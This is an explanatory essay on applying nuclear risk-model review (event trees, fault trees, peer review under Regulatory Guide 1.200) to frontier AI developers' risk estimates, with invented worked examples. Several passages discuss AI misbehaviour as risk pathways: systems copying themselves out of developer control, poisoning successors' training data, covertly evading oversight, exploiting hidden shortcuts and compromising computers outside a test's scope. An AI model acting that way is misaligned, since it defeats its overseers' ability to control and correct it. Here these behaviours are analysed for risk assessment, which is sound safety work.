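# Applying Nuclear Risk-Model Review to Frontier AI Developers' Risk Estimates

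## How nuclear regulators check a risk model they did not build

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) estimates how often a complex installation will suffer a serious accident and how bad the accident will be. The analyst lists the sequences of events that could end in harm, estimates a frequency for each and adds them up. The method developed mainly in the nuclear power industry, where serious accidents are too rare for anyone to measure their frequency directly. In the United States, the company that runs a plant usually supplies the plant's PRA. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, has spent about three decades working out how far it can rely on a model that it did not build and whose owner has a stake in the result.

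Frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI systems, also assess the dangers of their own products, and governments have to decide how much weight those assessments deserve. Whether any of the nuclear practice can be applied to AI depends on how it works in detail and on the assumptions behind it.

### A small event tree

A hypothetical plant loses its normal cooling about once every ten years, or 0.1 times a year. That loss is an initiating event, which the NRC's *Acceptability of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Results for Risk-Informed Activities* (Regulatory Guide 1.200, 2020) defines as a disturbance to steady operation that challenges the plant's control and safety systems and could lead to core damage, a release of radioactivity or both. The plant has two safety systems, either of which can restore cooling, and each fails once in every 100 times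 it is needed.

An event tree starts from the initiating event and branches at each safety system, depending on whether the system works. Every path ends at an end state, the defined outcome at which the analyst stops following the accident and counts it. This tree has only three paths.

| Path | Calculation | Frequency per year | End state |
|---|---|---|---|
| First system works | 0.1 × 0.99 | 0.099 | Core safe |
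| First fails, second works | 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.99 | 0.00099 | Core safe |
| Both fail | 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 | 0.00001 | Core damage |

So the plant should suffer core damage from this cause about once in 100,000 years. A real PRA has many initiating events, each with its own tree, and the core damage frequency is the sum of the frequencies of all the paths that end in core damage. The NRC counts an accident as core damage if it uncovers and heats the reactor core until severe fuel damage is likely, in enough of the core that a release would affect the health of people off the site.

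The estimate of one failure in 100 demands comes from a fault tree, which works in the opposite direction. The analyst starts with the failure of a safety system and traces back the faults that could cause it, such as a pump that does not start or an operator who misses a step, until reaching parts with measured failure rates. Suppose that in each system the pump fails in 6 of every 1,000 demands, a valve in 3 and the power supply in 1. The system then fails in about 10 of every 1,000 demands, or one in 100.

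The multiplication in the last row of the table holds only if the two systems fail independently. If they share a power supply, one fault in it disables both, and the core damage frequency rises to about 0.00011 a year, eleven times the first answer, even though neither system has become less reliable on its own. This is why the NRC wants a PRA to have at least enough detail to capture the dependencies designers built into the plant, including shared support systems and reliance on the same operator actions. An outsider who sees only the final figure cannot tell whether the analyst noticed the shared supply.

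### From the Reactor Safety Study to the 1995 policy statement

The nuclear industry worked without such figures for its first decades. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* describes early reactor safety as a conservative, qualitative philosophy, and says it took decades of searching to find a usable method for estimating accident probabilities. According to the NRC, quoted in a University of Idaho textbook, the early rules were based mainly on experience, test results and expert judgment, with engineering margins and defence in depth, which means putting several barriers between the hazard and the public.

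The NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), usually called WASH-1400 after its report number, was the agency's first systematic attempt to estimate the probabilities of reactor accidents. The analysts studied plants including Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania (Bartel, 2016, *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study*). The study's Executive Summary was plainly meant for readers outside the field, with questions and answers on topics such as whether a nuclear plant can explode like an atom bomb.

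In July 1977 the NRC set up a group under the physicist Harold Lewis to review WASH-1400. *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, by Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, followed in September 1978. In a policy statement of January 1979, the NRC withdrew "any explicit or implicit past endorsement" of the study's Executive Summary. It also agreed that the study's peer review had been inadequate, and called proper peer review fundamental to sound technical decisions. But staff could still distribute the study if they included the review group's report and the new policy statement with every copy, according to the Commission's instructions in Chilk (1979), *Staff Actions Regarding Risk Assessment Review Group Report*.

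Ten weeks later, in March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. WASH-1400 had identified key safety weaknesses that led to the accident, which restored the report's credibility, according to the American Nuclear Society. The accident is good evidence that the analysts had a useful list of what could go wrong. It is much weaker evidence about the frequencies they estimated, since one accident cannot settle whether a rare event is more or less common than predicted. It also doesn't resolve the complaint about peer review, because a model can be right about something important even if nobody had good grounds to trust it beforehand.

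The general policy came another sixteen years later, in August 1995, when the NRC issued a statement encouraging its staff and the industry to use PRA throughout regulation, as far as current methods and data allowed. PRA was to complement the older deterministic approach, in which engineers design against a fixed set of accidents with fixed margins. The statement did not specify what would make a particular PRA good enough. NRC staff proposed an approach to that question in 2000 and a phased plan in 2004, and issued the first version of Regulatory Guide 1.200 in February 2004, nearly thirty years after WASH-1400. Under the phased plan, the agency kept making decisions with the methods it had while the guidance was unfinished. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the electricity industry's research body, still presents this as an example to follow. Its slides treat incompleteness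 in a PRA as something to work on rather than a reason to wait (EPRI, 2026).

### The logic of Regulatory Guide 1.200

The guide lets the NRC avoid redoing the operator's work. It concerns the base PRA, the general model of a plant that the operator uses to produce results for particular requests. An operator may need only part of that model to seek permission to keep a diesel generator out of service for longer, but all of it to sort the plant's equipment by importance to safety.

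The operator first decides which measure of risk the model will produce, which plant states it will cover (full power, low power, shutdown) and which causes of trouble it will include, from equipment failures to fires, floods, earthquakes and high winds. The operator then builds the model to a consensus standard, which sets out what the profession considers an adequate PRA. Qualified peer reviewers compare the model with the standard and document its strengths and weaknesses. When the operator later relies on the model in an application, NRC staff can skip the in-depth review of the base PRA and concentrate on its key assumptions and the peer reviewers' concerns.

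The NRC points out that these pieces depend on each other. The standard gives reviewers something besides their own opinions to judge a model against, and the reviewers ensure that the operator is not the only one checking its work. Scope matters too, since a risk estimate may be low simply because the analyst left out earthquakes. NRC staff also review the standard itself, which the American Society of Mechanical Engineers and the American Nuclear Society publish jointly, and endorse it with written exceptions and clarifications.

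Some gaps in scope are tolerable. An operator can use a bounding analysis, a deliberately pessimistic calculation, to show that the missing part would not change the answer, or it can limit what it asks for. This flexibility has been necessary, because the standards themselves are incomplete. NRC's *Risk-Informed Activities Technical Guidance Program*, a web page that the agency last updated in March 2025, lists light-water standards for shutdown conditions, for consequences beyond the plant and for sites with several reactors as still in development. (Light-water reactors use ordinary water as coolant; the whole operating US fleet is of this type.)

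The shortcut also has limits. Following the guide is voluntary, and an operator may justify its PRA in another way. The NRC may review a PRA in more depth when the request is unique, the facts are unusual or the methods are new. An AI developer's first risk model would probably meet all three conditions, so a regulator that copied the guide would still begin with in-depth reviews and could use the shortcut only later. Even when a PRA is fully acceptable, the NRC expects its staff to weigh the result together with traditional engineering analysis, and allows them to decide partly on qualitative grounds.

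Revision 3, of December 2020, appears to still be in force. The NRC's list of its guides, *Power Reactors (Division 1)*, showed no later version when the agency updated it in August 2025. Revision 3 endorses the 2009 edition of the standard. The NRC has said it is planning another revision, which it expects to endorse a 2022 edition. Two notices from August 2026 concern related guidance. The NRC's *Acceptability of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Results for Non-Light Water Reactor Risk-Informed Activities* (2026) reissues, for trial use, the corresponding guide for other reactor types. The NRC's *Evaluations of Risk Assessments for Risk-Informed Decision-Making for Regulatory Applications* (2026) is draft guidance for the agency's own reviewers and was open for public comment until 21 September.

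### The four checks

Regulatory Guide 1.200 relies on the standard, peer review and keeping the model up to date. The regulator's own models, which are not part of the guide, provide a fourth check.

The standard breaks a PRA down into supporting requirements, each covering one thing a reviewer can check. It grades parts of the model by capability category, which measures how detailed and realistic the modelling is.

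In a peer review, qualified people who did not build the model check it against the standard. Most nuclear reviewers come from other operators and contractors. They record defects as findings, which the model's owner must resolve or justify.

The NRC also maintains its own plant models, which its staff use to produce a second estimate to compare with the operator's. This is the only one of the four checks in which the regulator does the calculation itself.

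Configuration control keeps the model matched to the plant as built and operated, and separates routine maintenance of the model from upgrades that need a new review. In an inspection procedure issued in September, the NRC (2026) tells inspectors to verify that an operator has a configuration control programme and that its PRA reflects the plant's actual design.

### What the checks presuppose

All four checks depend on the operator needing something from the NRC. Companies with the newer type of licence, which combines permission to build and to operate, must by law have a PRA before they load fuel and upgrade it every four years until they close the plant. Most operating plants hold older licences, and the NRC explains that for them Regulatory Guide 1.200 has mainly served voluntary applications. These operators apply because they want a licence amendment, and they need an acceptable PRA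 to get one. A regulator with nothing to grant or refuse could collect the same findings but would have no obvious way to make anyone act on them.

A rule that the NRC proposed in July 2026 would let operators benefit even more from their risk models. They could use changes in core damage frequency directly to decide whether they may alter a plant without the agency's prior approval. The alteration would have to add less than 5 in 10 million per reactor-year to that frequency, and the total would have to stay below 1 in 10,000. The invented plant above would pass the second test with separate power supplies and narrowly fail it with a shared one, so an analyst who overlooked a shared supply could wrongly conclude that the plant passed. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of experts that advises the Commission, addressed the concern about model quality in *Proposed Rulemaking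 on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026). It acknowledged that direct use of PRA raises such concerns, but said that decades of recurring peer reviews at operating plants show that they "can be mitigated". The letter gives no figures to support this. The committee was more concerned about safety margins and defence in depth, where operators would make qualitative judgments that NRC staff now validate, and it recommended that the agency audit those judgments early.

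The checks also depend on plants being similar. Light-water reactors can share a standard because they have broadly the same systems and fail in broadly the same ways. Even so, the NRC had to issue supplementary guidance for unbuilt light-water designs, because applicants could not meet some supporting requirements as written. Reactors with other coolants needed a separate standard, published in 2021, and the separate guide that is still in trial use. Peer review needed less change. The NRC describes the review process as largely technology-neutral, and the industry adapted most of its review guidance for the new reactor types from its existing guidance. If the same pattern holds outside the nuclear industry, AI regulators could borrow the review procedure more easily than the content of the standard.

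Operating records are harder to do without. The failure rates at the bottom of a fault tree come from equipment that has run for years, and the NRC expects a PRA to include the plant's own experience once it has any. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards doubted that the existing rules are enough for advanced reactors, because the NRC based them on experience with light-water plants and they reflect the weaknesses of that technology. Where records are sparse, the NRC has begun to accept other kinds of analysis. *A Perspective on Systematic Risk Evaluations* (Reckley, 2026) quotes the new licensing rule for commercial plants, under which an applicant may submit a PRA, other systematic risk evaluations or a combination. It also describes a draft of the rule that would have let some designs go without a PRA if even a bounding accident gave people off the site a dose of no more than 2.5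 rem in the first year. That test would have relied much more on consequences than on frequencies. The NRC removed the option from the final rule.

The last part of the procedure is trained reviewers, and the nuclear industry took a long time to produce them. Reviewers need to have built or reviewed other PRAs before they can judge a new one, and the industry gave them that experience by repeatedly reviewing its own models, one kind of hazard at a time. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, issued review guidance for internal events and for fire in 2008 and for external hazards in 2012, and it was 2019 before it merged them into the document that the NRC now endorses.

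## What AI developers' risk estimates contain today

Nuclear peer reviewers examine a model that uses accident sequences and failure rates to calculate a core damage frequency. Frontier AI developers publish a good deal about the dangers of their systems, but mostly in other forms. They announce whether an AI system has reached a capability threshold, or they argue in prose that a risk is "low". Quantified risk models, which estimate the frequency and amount of harm for each scenario, come mainly from outside researchers.

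### Capability thresholds

A capability threshold describes something an AI system might become able to do, and the developer commits to particular safeguards once a system can do it. OpenAI, for instance, determined that its Astra systems may have a "critical" level of cyber capability, so it required its strictest security safeguards for all work involving them. Many workloads stayed paused until staff could move them to environments that met the new requirements.

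To make that decision, OpenAI did not need to know how many attacks Astra would cause. Thresholds are attractive because a developer can act on them early, with poor information, but a reviewer who confirms that a system has crossed one learns little about how much harm will follow. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes capability scores as inputs to a risk model, not its output. A score does not cover who would misuse the system, which targets they would choose or how the harm would happen. Anthropic tests how far its systems could substitute for its own researchers, and Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* gives the scores as 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 62.8% for an unreleased system called Model 2. A risk model would have to supply several further assumptions to turn that difference into a change in the probability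 of a catastrophe.

Developers can also rewrite their thresholds. In August 2026 Anthropic updated its thresholds for automated AI research and for novel chemical and biological weapons. The wording of the weapons threshold changed from "significantly help" to "functionally substitute", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The new threshold seems harder to reach. If so, the same AI system could be over the old threshold but under the new one. A reviewer would need to know which version the developer applied, just as a nuclear reviewer needs to know what counts as core damage.

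In November, METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems and reviews developers' risk assessments, agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the systems Anthropic had in mid-July were low (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). But METR disputed Anthropic's reading of its early warning threshold, because it thought it plausible that those systems had already crossed it.

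### Anthropic's ratings

Anthropic releases each AI system with a system card, a document that describes tests and safeguards. It also publishes broader risk reports, and said in February 2026 that it expected to issue them every three to six months. These reports contain the clearest public examples of an argued judgement.

In its February report, Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from its systems automating research and development was "very low". In April, its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) rated the risk of misalignment from Claude Mythos Preview as "very low, but higher than for previous models". Misalignment means that an AI system acts on aims its developer did not intend. In its August report, Anthropic raised the general rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It cited recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees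 AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

The April wording is candid, but it shows a weakness of the scale. Anthropic thought the risk had risen, yet the label stayed the same, so a reader cannot tell whether the risk had risen by a tenth or tenfold. In the previous section's invented nuclear plant, a shared power supply made core damage eleven times as frequent, but an analyst using only words might have called both frequencies "very low".

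Rating a system by comparison with an earlier one has a related problem. In its July *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reasons that the new system is not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which it had assessed as posing very low alignment risk, and shows no new concerning alignment properties. This is a reasonable way to avoid repeating work, but it depends on the earlier assessment being right, and a series of such comparisons can let small increases accumulate. If five successive systems were each 50% riskier than the one before, a difference that might escape notice each time, the last would be more than seven times as risky as the system originally assessed.

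Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) gives one-word conclusions, but its analysis is more detailed. The misalignment section makes eight numbered claims about Mythos 5 and Model 2, several of them divided into sub-claims. Anthropic identifies eight pathways to catastrophe, such as an AI system copying itself out of the company's control or poisoning the training data of its successors. It then divides the expected harm by kind of misalignment: misalignment it has already observed, misalignment that might be pervasive but unnoticed, and misalignment that might appear only in particular contexts. For each kind, it considers some combination of how likely the misalignment is, how much harm would follow, and whether the company would stop it in time.

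That is close to the structure of a risk model, but with words instead of numbers. For example, Anthropic considers unknown severe pervasive misalignment "very unlikely" and thinks catastrophic harm from it is "somewhat likely" to be mitigated. Readers can't multiply these phrases together, and two careful readers could reach different estimates of the total risk without either making a mistake.

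A reviewer could still check much of the reasoning. The "very unlikely" conclusion rests on four weaker sub-claims, two that such misalignment is "unlikely" and two that it is "somewhat unlikely". Together they can support the stronger conclusion only to the extent that they are independent. Several of them depend on another claim, that the systems are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning an ability to intentionally get around the company's oversight. They depend on it because the absence of observed misalignment is reassuring only if a misaligned system could not have hidden it.

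Some invented figures show how much this can matter. Suppose a developer starts with a 20% estimate that its system is severely misaligned and runs two tests, each of which would miss the problem half the time and never raise a false alarm. Neither test finds a problem. If the tests miss independently, the chance of misalignment falls to about 6%. If they miss for the same reason, because the system can conceal the problem from both, the second test adds nothing and the chance falls only to about 11%. This is the same kind of dependence as in the shared power supply example. A reviewer can find it in a verbal argument as well as in an event tree, but cannot work out how much difference it makes without figures.

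METR (2026) reviewed the February report's section on automated research and development, using non-public material from Anthropic. It concluded that the report did not adequately support its "very low" rating, and its significant concerns included the rigour of the overall argument. A nuclear reviewer would classify these problems as findings, but METR had no calculation to rerun with the defects corrected.

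The reports also contain facts that a risk model would need. According to The Next Web, Anthropic revealed in August that its bioweapon filters had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months. A quantified model would include the filters' probability of blocking a dangerous request, and an analyst could set that probability to zero for the contractor traffic and see how much the risk estimate changed. With a verbal rating, the reader has to rely on Anthropic's judgment of how much the lapse mattered.

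### Safety cases

An argument made of claims and sub-claims, each supported by evidence, resembles what engineers call a safety case. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) define safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries used safety cases long before anyone proposed them for frontier AI.

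Two groups of researchers who favour quantified models think that safety cases are not enough on their own. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, worry that a developer who wants to complete the argument will exclude some of the risk by choosing a conveniently narrower context than the one people will use the system in. They add that a single failed claim can invalidate the whole case. Touzet and colleagues object that safety cases are not meant to list all the important scenarios or estimate how likely and severe they are. They want developers to use risk models as inputs to safety cases rather than replace the models with safety cases.

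The complaint about scope is at least as serious for a quantified model, since an analyst can also leave an awkward scenario out of an event tree. The objection about estimation seems stronger the more a decision depends on amounts of risk. A developer choosing whether to work next month on better filters or better monitoring needs some idea of how much risk each would remove, and a well-organised argument that the total risk is acceptable may not provide it.

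### What the European code asks for

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice goes further than most rules in asking developers for risk models. The Code is voluntary, and developers that sign it can use it to show compliance with the EU's AI Act. Touzet and colleagues note that it explicitly calls on signatories to model systemic risks, the Act's term for the large-scale risks of the most capable general-purpose models.

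The Code's safety and security chapter, as published by the European Commission in July 2025, treats modelling and estimation as separate tasks. Signatories must build scenarios for each systemic risk and use them to model the risk, with methods that are at least state of the art. They must then estimate the probability and severity of the harm. The Code accepts quantitative estimates, qualitative scores, or a matrix that pairs a verbal probability with a verbal impact. A signatory could therefore meet the estimation requirement with ratings much like Anthropic's, as long as it had done the modelling behind them. The scenarios would probably be more useful to a reviewer than the estimates.

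Developers have begun to write documents for this purpose. In its Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026, OpenAI (2026) explains how its practices align with the Code and with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act. The company's older Preparedness Framework, which defines levels such as "critical", remains the foundation. The assessments cover systems OpenAI has deployed externally and, in some cases, internal use, where the risk is that a system gets around oversight.

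### Probabilistic risk assessment for AI

The Code does not specify which methods count as state of the art. One of the most complete public candidates is the framework by Wisakanto and colleagues at the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment. They set out to adapt PRA to general-purpose AI and turned the method into a workbook for developers, evaluators and regulators.

The assessor starts with the AI system rather than a list of feared disasters. The framework has a taxonomy of a system's "aspects": its capabilities, its specialist knowledge and its affordances, meaning the actions that its tools and access make possible. The assessor works through the taxonomy and considers what hazards each aspect could create, alone or in combination. This is meant to counter a habit that Wisakanto and colleagues see in current practice, where assessors test for widely discussed dangers and leave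 the rest unexamined.

The assessor then traces pathways from those aspects to harm in society, working both forward from the aspects and backward from the harm. Nuclear analysts do something similar when they combine event trees with fault trees. A pathway may begin inside the AI system, pass through its interactions with other systems and its immediate surroundings, and end in effects that spread through society. Wisakanto and colleagues think the middle of this chain is the easiest part to understand. The inside of the system is hard to interpret, and social effects are hard to predict because they can amplify one another.

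Existing tests provide evidence for steps in a pathway. If the concern is unauthorised access to sensitive information, for example, analysis identifies how an attack could happen, and testing provides data on which vulnerabilities the system can exploit. The assessor records the reasoning and assumptions behind each estimate, and the tool combines the estimates into a report card.

Assessors place likelihood and severity in broad bands, for instance one for each order of magnitude. Wisakanto and colleagues argue that point probabilities would be too precise where there is little or no history to go on. If an assessor put the chance of a hypothetical event at 1% to 10% a year and the damage at $10 million to $100 million, the expected loss would be between $100,000 and $10 million a year, a hundredfold range. Such a range reflects the limited evidence, and it is still more informative than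 "low" because somebody can later say that it was wrong. But it is too coarse for some purposes. A reviewer would probably notice a tenfold error but could easily miss one that doubled the risk, because the wrong estimate could fall in the same band as the right one.

Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge that AI fits the original method poorly. An engineer can assess a power grid by combining the failure rates of generators, transformers and breakers. Modern AI systems can't be divided into components like these, so a fault tree has no component failure rates to build on. The researchers compare the problem to modelling a control system whose logic could rewrite itself while running. They respond by making the assessor's judgements explicit and comparable. This gives a reviewer much more to examine, although well-documented guesses can still be poor.

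### SaferAI's cyber models

SaferAI, where most of Touzet's co-authors work, has taken the opposite approach and studied a single kind of danger in depth. It has built nine risk models of cyberattacks in which the attackers use AI. All nine have the same basic structure. The analyst estimates how many actors might carry out the attack, how many attempts each makes in a year, how likely an attempt is to succeed and how much harm a successful attempt does. Multiplying these four numbers gives the expected harm per year.

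The chance of success is calculated from the probability of each step in a sequence, such as getting into a network and then moving through it. Analysts can make the estimates for attackers with and without help from an AI system. The difference is the uplift, which may include more attackers, more frequent attempts or better odds at a particular step. SaferAI took its inputs largely from human experts and from language models that simulated them, so any errors in those judgements carry over into the results.

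SaferAI combines the estimates using two standard tools, a Bayesian network and Monte Carlo sampling. A Bayesian network is a diagram of uncertain quantities in which arrows show which ones depend on which, so the probability of a late step can change with the outcome of an earlier one. In Monte Carlo sampling, a computer draws a value for every input from its range, calculates the harm, and repeats this thousands of times. The spread of the results shows how uncertain the estimate of harm is. Touzet and colleagues say that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to neglect dependencies between events, and they recommend building scenarios with quantification in mind from the start.

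These models are much closer to what a nuclear reviewer would recognise, but a developer would be better placed to build them than SaferAI, which has to work largely without developers' private records of misuse and safeguards. A nuclear operator, by contrast, knows its plant better than anyone. These are also the most detailed numerical models, but they mostly address different risks from the most detailed developer report, Anthropic's August report, which covers misalignment, automated research and chemical and biological weapons.

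### An invented ransomware estimate

A small model of SaferAI's type helps show what a reviewer would gain. All figures below are invented and describe no real AI system. Suppose a developer estimates the losses from ransomware attacks in which criminals use its AI system to break into an organisation, lock its data and demand payment.

| Input | Invented value | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Actors | 200 | 200 actors |
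| Attempts per actor | 5 a year | 1,000 attempts a year |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 2% | 20 successes a year |
| Loss per success | $500,000 | $10 million a year |

The 2% might be the product of three probabilities. For example, attackers might get into the network in 20% of attempts, gain control of enough machines in 25% of those break-ins, and then, in 40% of the cases where they gain control, lock data that the victim cannot restore. Multiplying 0.20, 0.25 and 0.40 gives 0.02.

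A reviewer could first note that the $10 million is the loss from all attacks that use the system, including some by criminals who would have attacked anyway. If the same 1,000 attempts would have succeeded 1% of the time without the AI system, they would have caused $5 million of losses, so only the other $5 million is uplift. A developer might call either the total or the uplift "low", and a reader who saw only that word would not know which one it described.

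The reviewer next checks the steps. The 25% figure for gaining control may come from tests on typical networks. But organisations that let attackers in are likely to have weak defences elsewhere too, so the right figure for them could be 50%. That would raise the overall chance of success to 4% and double the estimate to $20 million. The reviewer can identify the faulty step and show how correcting it changes the result.

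A reviewer should also check the uncertainty in the total. Suppose each of the four inputs in the table has a 90% chance of lying between half and twice its stated value, with errors in either direction equally likely. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that the logarithm of each input follows a bell curve. If the four errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the total has a 90% chance of falling between $2.5 million and $40 million. If they all rise and fall together, perhaps because a better AI system attracts more criminals and also makes each of them more effective, the range is about $600,000 to $160 million. The median is $10 million in both cases, but with independent errors the average is about $14 million, because the bad outcomes are further from the median than the good ones. A reviewer should therefore ask whether the developer has reported the median or the average.

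None of these checks makes the $10 million estimate accurate, and a developer with poor inputs could use the table to appear more certain than it is. Ransomware estimates are also relatively easy to check, because attacks are frequent enough for a reviewer to compare the 20 predicted successes with a year of incident reports. Nobody can make that comparison for the risk of unknown severe misalignment discussed in Anthropic's report. A developer could estimate that risk, but the estimate would depend on judgement at nearly every step.

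## Setting starting events, system boundaries and end states

The invented ransomware estimate starts with a criminal's attempt and ends with victims' losses in dollars. If another developer started with a stolen copy of its AI system and stopped at the break-in to a victim's computers, nobody could compare the two results. A developer therefore has to decide first which events start a sequence, what the risk model represents and where the sequence ends. Nuclear analysts have settled these questions for conventional reactors, but newer designs have reopened some of them.

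### How nuclear analysts find initiating events

In the late 1940s, reactor planners and reviewers identified possible accidents mostly by imagining them. The physicist Edward Teller chaired the first US committee on reactor safeguards, which asked each reactor's planner to imagine the worst possible accident and design against it. The committee then tried to think of a worse one, and if it succeeded, it judged the planner's analysis inadequate. The NRC describes this process in *Technology-Inclusive Identification of Licensing Events for Commercial Nuclear Plants*, a guide to finding the accidents that a design must take into account. The guide also quotes Clifford Beck, a regulator who admitted in 1959 that "it is never entirely assured that all potential accidents have been examined".

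The guide's method starts from the plant's design. Analysts list the significant sources of radioactive material, including spent fuel and waste, and the barriers between each source and the outside world. They then list the safety functions that keep the material in, such as removing heat, and the equipment and operator actions each function depends on. From these lists, they can search for starting events in two ways. In an inductive search, they take one part of the plant at a time and consider what would happen if it failed. In a deductive search, they start with an unwanted result and work back to the failures that could cause it. The NRC suggests combining techniques, especially for new designs with little operating history.

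This produces more events than anyone could model separately, so analysts group them, starting from the safety functions. A failed pump and a stuck valve that both stop the normal cooling require the same backup systems, so one event tree can cover both. In the invented plant from the first section, the 0.1 losses of cooling a year might consist of 0.07 pump failures and 0.03 stuck valves.

The nuclear standard distinguishes hazard events from initiating events. It gives the example of a hurricane, which is reproduced by GlobalSpec, a catalogue of technical standards. During the hurricane, the plant may shut down automatically, its operators may shut it down, or it may keep running. If it keeps running, there has been a hazard event but no initiating event.

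### Why the count stops at core damage

The NRC's safety goals include objectives for public health, but most PRAs end at core damage or a large early release of radioactive material, without estimating the resulting deaths or injuries. A release is early if it happens before people nearby can take protective action. The NRC typically uses core damage frequency as a surrogate for the risk of delayed deaths, and large early release frequency as a surrogate for the risk of early deaths.

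How many people die after core damage depends on the wind, the local population and the speed of evacuation. Two identical plants, one near a city and one in a desert, could have the same core damage frequency and very different expected deaths. Ending the analysis at core damage lets a regulator compare plants on the parts of the risk that operators control. US aviation rules similarly limit the probability of failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing to one in a billion per flight-hour, whatever the number of passengers (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*).

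A surrogate is only as good as its link to the harm it stands for. White's *Risk Metrics* shows how to derive the nuclear values from the health objectives and points out significant conservatisms and assumptions in the derivation. A single surrogate can also hide whether a plant is good at preventing accidents or at containing them, which a reviewer can see when there are separate goals. In 1990 the NRC adopted three goals for new designs: core damage less than once in 10,000 years, a large release less than once in a million years, and containment failure in fewer than one in ten severe accidents. A plant right at the core damage and containment limits would have a containment failure once in 100,000 years, which is ten times the limit for large releases. To meet that limit as well, more than nine in ten of those failures would have to release relatively little.

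Core damage has little meaning as an end state for a reactor whose fuel is already liquid. In August 2026 the NRC issued a draft guide, *Comprehensive Risk Metrics and Associated Risk Performance Objectives for Commercial Nuclear Plants*, on developing broader measures. Plants have been easy to compare partly because they could all suffer the same kind of accident, and AI developers can't assume this is true of their systems.

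### What could start an AI accident sequence

A misuse attempt is the most familiar candidate for a starting event. SaferAI's cyber models use it, attempts are frequent enough to count, and many of a developer's safeguards act after one begins. But a developer sees only the attempts that pass through its own service, and it has to decide what counts as one. If a criminal sends 500 requests while preparing a single attack, the developer could count one attempt or 500, and the chance of success per attempt changes accordingly. Unlike pumps in a nuclear plant, attackers also change their behaviour in response to safeguards.

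Theft of model weights is easier to define as a starting event. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run it. A theft removes the developer's filters, account checks and monitoring at once, much as the loss of a shared power supply disables two cooling systems. However, developers have little data to estimate how often theft will happen, and they cannot see what the thieves do next. Theft could also be the end state of a risk model for the developer's security. Nuclear analysts are used to this kind of overlap, since core damage ends one stage of a full PRA and starts the next.

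Another candidate for the initiating event is an unsanctioned action by an agent, meaning an AI system that uses tools to carry out tasks in many steps. This covers accidents that nobody intended, but it is hard to decide which actions should count. In its August 2026 technical report on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI notes that developers often want agents to find hidden shortcuts, which makes it difficult to separate acceptable shortcuts from unacceptable ones during training. Counting every shortcut would produce constant initiating events, most of them insignificant, while counting only serious breaches would start the risk model after most of the accident has happened.

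A misconfigured test environment most closely resembles an equipment fault, because staff can inspect for it and fix it. But a wrong network setting usually does no harm until an agent or an intruder exploits it, so it fits better in the risk model as a fault that disables a barrier than as an initiating event. Listing it as an initiating event can also lead to double counting. If there are ten misconfigurations a year and agents exploit one of them, there is one accident a year. An analyst who entered both the misconfigurations and the agents' actions as initiating events and added the results would count two accidents.

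The nuclear approach to grouping starting events seems to carry over well. Fraud and ransomware attempts through a developer's service both have to get past its account checks and filters, so they could share the first branches of an event tree. A ransomware attempt using stolen weights belongs in a different group because it doesn't have to get past those safeguards.

### Where to draw the boundary

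The narrowest boundary contains only the trained model. It lets evaluators run identical tests on several models and compare the results, but a model's behaviour depends heavily on everything around it. OpenAI measured how readily its agents compromised computers outside the scope of a test. In preliminary experiments, running the agents with the instructions and supporting software of Codex, the company's coding product, could reduce that tendency to less than 1% of its previous level. An analyst who looked only at the trained model would have no basis for choosing between the two figures.

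Drawing the boundary around the AI system solves this problem, since the system includes its safeguards, instructions, tools and access. This boundary also matches what customers use. But one trained model can end up in thousands of systems, as customers connect it to their own tools and data. Ziosi and colleagues report that no standard way exists to list the dependencies among these parts or to say who is responsible where they meet, which creates blind spots at those points.

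A boundary around the developer's whole operation also includes training, testing, internal research and the computers they run on. This is the closest equivalent of a nuclear plant, because one organisation controls it and keeps its records. However, the operation is large and changes quickly, and reviewers would need access to commercially sensitive details. The boundary would still exclude the systems that customers build unless the developer added them.

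The widest boundary includes society's defences, such as the security of likely targets, the police and the hospitals that treat victims. These defences largely determine how much harm results, but developers don't control them or know much about them. If each developer guessed how quickly a hospital recovers from ransomware, their risk estimates would differ for reasons unrelated to their AI systems. A regulator could give them all the same assumptions. Nuclear regulation has a precedent for this. According to the NRC, an applicant with a reactor design but no site uses postulated site parameters instead of real ones.

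### Where to stop counting

An intermediate end state, such as unauthorised access to an outside system, has many of the advantages of core damage as an end state. Investigators can often establish that it happened, it is much more common than a catastrophe, and the analyst doesn't have to predict what an intruder will do next. But it puts viewing one person's file in the same category as controlling a hospital's network. It is also irrelevant to risks that involve no break-in, such as help with a biological weapon. Touzet and colleagues say that published AI scenarios do not usually cover the whole chain from hazard to harm, and they consider this a gap.

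End states measured in deaths and dollars are closer to what the public cares about, and they let a government compare cyberattacks with pandemics. But errors accumulate along the chain of events, and a developer knows least about the last steps. A few enormous events may also dominate the total. Combining deaths and dollars into a single figure requires a value judgment about how many dollars a death is worth.

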